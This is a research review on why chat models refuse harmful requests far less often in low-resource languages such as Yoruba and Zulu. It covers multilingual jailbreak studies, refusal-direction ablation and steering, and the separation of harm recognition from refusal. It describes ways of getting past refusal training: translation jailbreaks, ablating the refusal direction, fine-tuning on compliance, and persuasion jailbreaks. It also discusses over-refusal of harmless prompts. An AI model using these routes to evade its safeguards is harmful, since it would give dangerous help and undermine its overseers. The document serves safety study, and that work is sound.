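# Shared harm recognition across languages and the weakness of refusal in low-resource languages

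## Background on refusal training, resource levels and reading activations

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training works much better in some languages than in others. A model may refuse a request in English and then answer the same request in Yoruba, a West African language with little text in most training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave 572 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and it complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. This may be a recognition failure, in which the model's internal state on reading the Yoruba request looks no different from its state on reading a harmless one. Or it may be an action failure, in which the internal state marks the request as harmful just as strongly as in English, but later processing does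 not turn this into a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, point out that an outside observer cannot tell the two apart. The two failures also call for different repairs, so it is worth looking inside the model to find out which one occurred.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of it. It learns to refuse mostly in a second, much smaller round of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model rates highly.

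Much of this safety training is in English. A model that refuses in Thai or Swahili may have seen few or no safety examples in that language, so the refusal has to carry over from English through whatever the two languages share inside the model. Wang and colleagues call this English-centric alignment and note that it generalises poorly.

A study of refusal needs to measure responses to both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate is the remaining share. The harmless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Without the harmless refusal rate, a model that answers every Amharic message with a confused apology would look well protected in Amharic. A language is safety-aligned for a given model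 if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so the same language can be safety-aligned for one model and not for another.

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is, loosely, one with little text in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they trained on, so researchers use proxies, which vary between studies.

Aziz and colleagues measure a language's resource level by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. They class a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Among their 23 languages, Polish and Japanese are high-resource, Hindi, Korean and Thai are medium-resource, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource. They call this measure a coarse proxy. The other common criterion comes from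 Joshi and colleagues, who in 2020 sorted the world's languages into classes from 0 (least resourced) to 5 (most resourced) by the data available for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, lists these classes alongside the number of first-language speakers. The table adds the Common Crawl tier for the languages that Aziz and colleagues also cover.

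| Language | First-language speakers | Joshi class | Common Crawl share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | above 1% |
| Polish | 40 million | 4 | above 1% |
| Thai (Central) | 20.7 million | 3 | 0.1–1% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | not covered |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | below 0.1% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | not covered |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | not covered |

The two criteria rank the four languages they share in the same order. Neither follows the number of speakers. Yoruba has more first-language speakers than Polish and about nine times as many as Belarusian, yet it is in class 2 while Belarusian is in class 3. Tajik and Bashkir are both in class 1, although Tajik has nearly eight times as many speakers as Bashkir.

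A claim about "low-resource languages" depends on which languages the researchers tested. Wang and colleagues list Polish, Thai and Yoruba together in a footnote as mid- and low-resource. Ivanova objects that Polish and Thai have far more data and tools than Yoruba, which leaves Yoruba as the only clearly low-resource language out of fourteen. The objection seems right on either criterion. Whichever criterion a study uses, a difference between tiers need not come from the amount of training data, because languages with little web text also tend to have worse machine translation.

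### Reading harm from activations

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. This running total is called the residual stream. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the size most of this research uses, each vector has a few thousand entries. $x_{i,l}(t)$ denotes the vector, or activation, at token position $i$ and layer $l$ when the model processes the text $t$.

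Researchers must choose which token position to read. The vector at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token of the request is the first position where the model has the whole request to work with. A few template tokens follow, which the chat software inserts to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Llama 3.1 has five: a marker that closes the user's turn, three tokens that together label the next turn as the assistant's, and a double line break. These positions are convenient because the tokens are the same for every request in every language, so any difference between the vectors there has to come from the text before them. Wang and colleagues took their directions from such positions, and in Llama the first and last of the five worked best. The choice of position could also affect the findings, since harm and refusal may be separate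 quantities inside the model.

The standard way to find harm in these vectors is almost embarrassingly simple. Run a set of harmful requests $D_H$ and a set of harmless ones $D_N$ through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

$$r_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{t \in D_H} x_{i,l}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_N|}\sum_{t \in D_N} x_{i,l}(t)$$

The subject matter of individual requests largely averages out, leaving whatever the harmful set has in common and the harmless set lacks. Ideally this is harm, but it could include other things, such as a difference in phrasing between the two sets.

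Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. The projection $s(x) = \hat r \cdot x$ then gives each activation a single number, which is higher the further the activation lies towards the harmful side. Aziz and colleagues call $\hat r$ a harmfulness direction and $s(x)$ the harmfulness score. Wang and colleagues use the same subtraction but call the result a refusal direction. The two names fit two uses of the vector, which are reading the model's estimate of how harmful a request is and changing whether the model refuses. Whether a single vector can properly serve both uses is an open question at this point.

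A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Logistic regression is the usual choice, and a cut-off on the harmfulness score is about the simplest probe possible. Studies report how well a score separates harmful requests from harmless ones as the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

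AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful requests in English score between 6 and 9, harmless ones score between 0 and 3, and the model refuses whatever scores above 5. Suppose also that every score is 4 points lower in Yoruba, so harmful requests score between 2 and 5 and harmless ones between −4 and −1. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in both languages, yet the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Yoruba. This score shift doesn't fit either of the two failures from the opening very well, because the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones but registers the harm more weakly than in English. Much of the debate over refusal in low-resource languages is about how to describe this middle case.

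The silhouette score instead measures how compact and far apart the harmful and harmless groups are. Each activation's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the other group. The average over all activations lies between −1 and 1, with higher values meaning better separation. Because the score uses distance in the whole space, spread in directions unrelated to harm lowers it. Two groups that a hyperplane separates without error can still have a low score if they are widely spread in the thousands of other dimensions. A lower score in Thai than in English is therefore weak evidence that harm is harder to read in Thai. Wang and colleagues rely on silhouette scores and Aziz and colleagues on AUROC, which may explain some of their disagreement.

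### Changing activations

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A network can encode facts about its input that don't affect its output, and a good enough classifier will find them. To learn whether refusal depends on a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

There are two standard changes. Ablation removes the direction:

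$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

The term $\hat r \cdot x$ is the activation's projection, so the formula subtracts exactly the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat r$. The new projection is zero and everything at right angles to $\hat r$ stays as it was. If the model stops refusing, then its refusals depended on that part. Addition pushes the other way:

$$x' = x + \lambda r$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. If the model now refuses requests it answered before, adding more of this direction is enough to cause refusal.

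Andy Arditi and colleagues popularized the method in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction in the residual stream. Ablating this direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. In practice, addition works at a single layer, but ablation has to cover every layer, presumably because later layers can write the direction back in. The work was in English, and the multilingual studies mostly reuse its method and prompts.

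Joad and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), have since challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They find several refusal-related directions that are geometrically distinct. Steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. The directions differ mainly in how the model refuses, from citing a policy to asking for missing context. One direction may well be enough for studying how often a model refuses, but it doesn't fully describe how refusal works.

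The subtraction gives a candidate direction for every layer and position, and somebody has to pick one. Wang and colleagues ablate each candidate in turn and keep the one that most lowers a refusal score, computed from the model's probabilities $p_t$ for the first token $t$ of its answer:

$$\log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

$R$ is a short list of tokens that typically open a refusal in a given language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. The selection procedure also discards candidates that change the model's first-token probabilities too much. Because the procedure selects a direction whose ablation reduces refusal, ablating that direction is expected to reduce refusal in the language it came from, so tests in other languages are more informative.

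Interventions also have limits. In a language where the model already complies with nearly everything, ablation has almost no refusal left to remove, so a small effect there is hard to interpret. If adding the direction makes a model refuse in Yoruba, this shows that the later steps work when they receive a strong enough signal, but not whether the model produces any such signal on its own. Testing that requires a probe, so the better studies combine probes with interventions.

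### The PolyRefuse prompts

Most experiments on activations across languages use the PolyRefuse prompts or an extension of them. Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by taking the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used and translating them into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The harmful prompts come from three safety test sets, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Each language has 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for computing directions, a validation set of 32 for choosing among the directions, and 572 harmful prompts for testing. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer, for a total of 23, with larger training sets and the same number of harmful test prompts. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

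A major strength of this parallel design is that the model gets the same requests in every language. If the translations are sound, a gap between English and Khmer cannot come from harsher or milder requests. That is a large assumption, because if the Khmer version of a request is garbled, the model may fail to recognize the harm only because of the bad translation.

Researchers usually check translated prompts by translating them back into English and scoring how close they are in meaning to the originals, on a scale up to 100. Wang and colleagues report 91.4 for Dutch and 72.4 for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues report 91.8 for Yoruba using a measure of the same name, so the scores probably depend on the details of the measurement and are of little use for comparisons between papers. Aziz and colleagues also acknowledge that this check can't establish whether a translation reads naturally or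 whether speakers of the language would find the request as harmful as the original. Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand. She is not a native speaker of the three target languages, so she relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident about the Bashkir translations.

Before sampling the prompts used to compute a direction, Wang and colleagues drop harmful prompts with a negative refusal score, meaning the model is more likely than not to begin with something other than a refusal. This removes few prompts in English, but in a low-resource language where the model seldom refuses, it leaves a small and perhaps unusual group. A direction computed from that group may reflect those few requests more than the language.

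The harmless prompts from Alpaca are easy negatives because they differ from requests for weapons or fraud in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. A probe can separate the two sets by detecting alarming words, so a high AUROC against Alpaca alone leaves some doubt about whether the probe detects harm or only the vocabulary that usually comes with it. Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, would make the test stricter.

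## How much less often models refuse in low-resource languages

In October 2023 two research groups showed that OpenAI's chat models gave harmful answers far more often in some languages than in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages, gave the translations to GPT-4, and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators then labeled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. The table shows results for English and seven of the other languages, with the resource levels Yong and colleagues assigned.

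| Language | Resource level | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Thai | mid | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | mid | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

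GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of the English requests and about half of those in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That is the right measure for an attacker who can try several languages, but the rate for someone using only Zulu is 53%. The 79% figure also allows four tries per request, compared with one in English. The same measure is 11% for four high-resource languages and 22% for four mid-resource ones, so the extra tries explain only a small part of the gap with English.

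GPT-4 engaged with fewer requests in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, but in Hmong this was not because it refused more. It refused less than 5% of the Hmong requests, the lowest share of any language, and most of its Hmong answers were unclear. It repeated phrases, explained a sensitive word without giving instructions, took "script" to mean a stage play, or only identified the language and translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues did not determine whether poor translations or GPT-4's weak command of the languages caused the unclear answers.

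Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, with the same cut-offs that Aziz and colleagues later used, and had GPT-4 label the answers as unsafe, safe or invalid. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 0.6% in English, 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%, in the same order.

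Each of those averages covers only three languages, and unsafe rates differ a lot within a tier. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali requests but only 7.9% of the Swahili ones, the same rate as in high-resource Vietnamese. Without Bengali, its low-resource average would be about 8%, below the medium-resource average. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-4, whose unsafe rate was higher in every low-resource language than in any medium-resource one.

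The two studies used the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results on Bengali, with 13.3% engagement in one and 12.7% unsafe answers in the other, despite different requests, translators and judges. (Their results on Thai were less similar.) So the choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between their headline numbers. Yong and colleagues didn't count Bengali as low-resource. Their low-resource languages were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, which have much less text online than Bengali.

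### Figures for newer models

Developers have replaced both models many times since 2023, and few figures exist for their successors in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili. Human annotators judged a response acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. For both open models, acceptability in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English level. It was also lower in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese than in English.

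That gap is much narrower than the one Yong and colleagues found in Zulu, but the two are only loosely comparable. Some of the institutes' prompts were benign, and a response can be acceptable without being a refusal. The languages were also easier. None has as little text available as Hmong, and Swahili had been one of ChatGPT's better languages in 2023. The model may matter more than the language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of African evaluation projects, reports that results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. The institutes anonymised the models' results, so readers can't tell which did better.

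Developers' own reports provide little evidence about low-resource languages. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models, but these overall results don't show how the model behaves in Yoruba or Lao. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found minimal differences across seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). Each of these makes up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, so the comparison includes no low-resource language.

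The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. The brief also explains why the cause of a harmful answer can be hard to identify. Commercial products often use separate classifiers to screen requests and answers, and someone testing a product from outside sees only the combined result, so a harmful answer in Zulu might come from a weaker model, a weaker classifier or both.

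Most of the remaining evidence comes from academic studies. Aziz and colleagues found that open models' refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9% as resource level dropped across 23 languages. The most informative recent study of closed models is *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 alongside six open models. None of the four closed models is still its developer's strongest, so the gap could well be different in the newest ones.

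### What counts as a failure

The compliance rate counts an answer whether the model gave harmful help, misunderstood the request, replied in the wrong language, or wrote something unusable. By this measure, GPT-4 complied with 95% of the Hmong requests, although it engaged with only 29% of them.

Counting only harmful answers has the opposite fault, because incoherent answers then make a model look safe. In Deng and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's unsafe rate fell from 2.2% in high-resource languages to 1.7% in low-resource ones, but its rate of invalid answers rose from 5.7% to 33.1%. The effect is even clearer in Vicuna, an open model without safety tuning, whose unsafe rate fell from 57% in English to 23% in Bengali. Three quarters of its Bengali answers were invalid, and under 2% were safe.

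Nawal and colleagues separate these outcomes for models that can fetch web pages. Each of their 296 harmful requests includes the address of a page that directly assists the harmful task. If the model fetches the page, it receives the text and then writes an answer. The researchers translated the requests into six languages but kept the pages in English. They classify Chinese and Hindi as higher-resource and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole as lower-resource, based on each language's share of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text.

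GPT-4o scored each answer for harm. A second automatic judge sorted a sample of the harmless answers into refusals, failures (generic, mistaken or garbled text) and borderline cases. In a separate test without the tool, the researchers checked whether each model understood the request by asking it to summarise the request in English. The table gives averages for English and for the four lower-resource languages. All columns except "Understood" show shares of the answers that models wrote after fetching the page.

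| Models | Request language | Understood | Harmful | Refused | Failed | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | English | 99.0% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | Lower-resource | 32.0% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | English | 99.7% | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | Lower-resource | 78.7% | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
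| Closed | English | 99.8% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Closed | Lower-resource | 87.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The harm rates are high even in English. The model is given a page of harmful instructions, and 80 of the 296 requests ask it to reproduce copyrighted text. The rates are therefore useful for comparing languages, but they are a poor guide to the rates in ordinary chat.

For the smallest models, harm falls from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in lower-resource languages because the models fail at the task more often. Refusal stays near 25%, while failed answers rise from 8.2% to 22.0%. Nawal and colleagues checked this request by request, leaving out the copyright cases. When a small model had understood the request, harm was about level, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. When it had not, harm fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. A model that does harm in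 response to a request it can't summarise is presumably just repeating what the English page contains.

The closed models, by contrast, understood most of the requests, and their failed answers rose by only two points. Their refusal rate fell from 47.9% to 32.4% and their harm rate rose from 46.5% to 60.7%, so they did become less likely to refuse. A shortage of text in a language doesn't fully explain this, because the closed models' harm rate was even higher in Chinese and Hindi, at 67.2%. The groups in the table also differ in developer, age and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

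The steady 25% for the small models excludes requests for which a model never fetched the page. The small models fetched it for 61.7% of the English requests and 92.1% of those in the lower-resource languages. If most of the requests without a fetch were refusals, the small models refused considerably less often overall in the lower-resource languages. Harmful answers became less common per fetched page, but as a share of all requests they rose by 7 to 9 points in Swahili and Haitian Creole and did not clearly change in Igbo or Lao.

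### Errors from translation and judging

A bad translation can make refusal look weaker than it is. Deng and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their native speakers' translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. But Google Translate handles the languages they tested fairly well, and the problem is worse in a language like Igbo.

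Nawal and colleagues translated their requests with OpenAI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each translation kept the meaning and the harmful intent, and it accepted 97% of the Haitian Creole translations but only 74% of the Igbo ones. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 202 Igbo requests that Gemini and two other automatic judges had all accepted. Across the ten models, the rate of fetching was 27.5 points higher in Igbo than in English on the full set of requests, and 23.3 points higher on the accepted ones. Translation errors therefore account for some of the effect, but most of it remains. All three judges were language models, and the researchers could not find suitable native speakers to check the requests.

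Translation also complicates judging the models' answers. Many researchers translate answers back into English before labelling them, because they think judging safety doesn't require a very good translation. Nawal and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge the answers in their original language, then checked this method by translating a sample and judging it again. In Igbo, the share that GPT-4o labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% after translation. Without labels from Igbo speakers, we can't tell whether GPT-4o missed harm in the Igbo text or the translation software turned broken Igbo into usable English.

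That shift of ten points can explain only a minor part of the small models' fall in harm, even though it is almost as large. The small models wrote about 71% of their answers to Igbo and Swahili requests in English, where the problem doesn't arise. The closed models mostly answered in the language of the request, so if GPT-4o missed harm in those answers, the true rise in harm is larger than the reported one.

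Automatic judges also sometimes disagree with people. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Deng and colleagues report 0.86 between GPT-4 and human evaluators. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of safety in Indian languages, reports 0.81 to 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the judge only has to separate safe from unsafe answers, and lower values when it has to grade the answers. In *IndicSafe* (2026), another South Asian benchmark, GPT-4o and bilingual annotators chose among four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), and the average kappa was 0.64. Judges seem to do worse on finer distinctions, though the studies used different answers and judges. Nawal and colleagues used an automatic judge for one such distinction, between refusals and failed answers, and no human checked it, so their figures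 of 24% refused and 22% failed are best read as estimates.

An automatic judge that works in English may be unreliable in other languages, including high-resource ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in the safety institutes' joint test, the largest gaps between the automatic judge and human annotators were in Japanese and Telugu. Refusals can also take different forms across languages. Vij and colleagues found that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which they attributed to politeness. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Swahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A measure based only on the opening words, like the refusal score that Wang and colleagues used to choose a direction, could miss the polite refusals and count some of the warnings as refusals.

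### Harmless requests as a control

Yong et al. and Deng et al. measured the gap using only harmful requests. A low refusal rate on these requests can mean that the model no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or that it still does but has become more likely to answer any request.

Harmless tasks can also show whether safety training makes a model less useful. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on examples in ten languages. When every example was a response to an unsafe request, the share of safe answers in a small test rose from 82% to 98%, but accuracy on two tests of general language ability fell from 47% to 35%. They suggest that curt refusals in the training data partly caused this drop. However, accuracy only indirectly measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model can get a question wrong without refusing it.

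Nawal and colleagues used a more direct control. They kept the page address but replaced the harmful request with a plain request for a summary. In English, the small models fetched the page for 97.2% of the harmless requests and 61.7% of the harmful ones, a difference of 35.5 points. In Igbo, the rates were 93.7% and 92.2%, a difference of only 1.5 points. These models could correctly summarise only 10% of the harmful Igbo requests, so they seem to have failed to recognise the harm because they didn't understand the requests.

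Poor understanding explains less of what the closed models did. In Igbo they fetched the page for 95.3% of the harmless requests, the same as in English, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. They could summarise about 74% of the harmful Igbo requests. The case is clearer in Lao, where they could summarise 95% of the requests and, when asked outright, labelled 79% of them harmful, compared with 91% in English. Yet they fetched the page for about 76% of the Lao requests, nearly twice the English rate. This resembles an action failure, but the evidence is indirect, because a model that labels a request harmful when asked may not have judged it harmful on its own before fetching the page.

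## Recognising harm and refusing as separate internal steps

Early work on refusal directions often treated a single direction as representing both harm and refusal. This is hard to check in English because a well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, so a direction that tracks harm also tracks refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The experiments are in English, but they are directly relevant to low-resource languages because an action failure, in which a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, is only possible if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

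### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues first gave three open chat models harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without the template tokens that follow a request. Without these tokens, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 (8 billion) and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 (7 billion). Both conditions included the whole request, so Zhao and colleagues suspected that a model recognises harm by the last token of the request but forms much of its decision to refuse while processing the template tokens.

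To test this, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless requests, which gave two cluster centres, $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}$, for each layer and position. They then measured which centre the activation $h$ of each exception was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

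Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so a positive $s$ means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, activations mostly fell on the side that matched whether the request was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed for these two kinds of request, which grouped by whether the model had refused them.

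One weakness of the comparison is that Zhao and colleagues probably didn't test both positions on the same harmful requests. For the earlier position, they could use requests that a model answered only when they removed the template, but for the later position they needed requests that it answered with the template in place. Clusters also can't show that the model uses the information that separates them, so the steering experiments matter more.

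### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last template token. The two were quite different, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one to harmless requests could cause refusal. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The researchers speculate that a harm signal is sometimes not enough on its own to produce a refusal.

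Both directions can cause refusal, so this test doesn't tell them apart. The researchers needed a task in which recognising more harm and being readier to refuse lead to opposite answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is also a typical way to start a refusal. Adding a direction to a harmless request should change the reply from "No" to "Certainly" if the direction represents harm, and leave it at "No" if it represents only refusal.

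In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction on harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results for Llama 3 were consistent with these.

The size of the effect depended on the kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting a harmfulness direction computed from the same category made Qwen2 reply "No" every time. A direction computed from requests about political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and the average direction over all categories did so 52% of the time. Refusal directions varied less across categories. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those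 for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness directions.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. This result fits the idea that refusal forms late. But the two conditions are harder to compare because they differ in where the researchers intervened as well as in which direction they used.

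A later replication was only partly successful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which matched the strength of the push and included a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly the wrong way, towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen models than for Llama. The same paper found a cosine similarity of just 0.16 between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, so the geometric separation extends to newer kinds of model.

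### When recognition and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues also averaged $s$ over all layers at the last token of the request and called the result the model's "belief" about harm, though it only measures distance. They used this average as a detector, counting a request as harmful if the value was positive. The table shows how often the detector was right when the model's behaviour was wrong. The last two columns cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. One type rewords the request persuasively, and the other places it inside a fixed text.

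| Model | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused | Persuasion jailbreaks | Fixed-text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The clearest case is the harmless XSTest prompts that models refused even though the models' activations mostly lay on the harmless side. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "strangle" options in financial trading.

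Almost all the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still registered internally as harmful, which looks like a failure to act on recognised harm. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests they answered registered as harmless, so recognition seems to have failed too, even in English and without a jailbreak. Some of these requests belong to categories that models seldom refuse, and the models' threshold for harm may differ from that of the people who labelled the data.

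Fine-tuning provides a clearer example of a model failing to refuse requests that its activations still mark as harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models then complied with new harmful requests too, but their "belief" scores on those requests hardly changed. This doesn't show whether the same thing happens in low-resource languages, where the model may never have learned to refuse.

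### Doubts about the harm reading, and the several directions of refusal

The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) identified malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere. The paper attributes this drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns in the prompts. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2 detector caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in a moderation test set from OpenAI, but 94.1% after they added a small number of examples from that category. A low harm reading can therefore mean that the examples used to compute the direction don't cover that kind of request. This could also happen when researchers apply a direction computed from English requests to requests in Yoruba.

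Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof. They tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that harm and refusal could be interleaved differently in other models.

The refusal side is also more complicated than the single direction that Arditi and colleagues described. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

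$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

and any such $r$ strengthens refusal when added. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues found a higher similarity of 0.89, but their categories were all kinds of harmful request, while the 11 categories also include refusals for other reasons, such as missing context.

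A single direction can also miss some refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating the refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused lay among the prompts it answered along that direction. Zhao and colleagues had instead found that wrongly refused prompts grouped with refused harmful ones at the last template token. A weak reading along one refusal direction therefore does not prove that the model has no refusal signal.

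### Three explanations of a low-resource failure

A model that refuses harmful requests in English may answer them in Yoruba for one of three basic reasons: it doesn't recognise the harm (recognition failure), it recognises the harm too weakly to trigger refusal (score shift), or it fully recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse (action failure).

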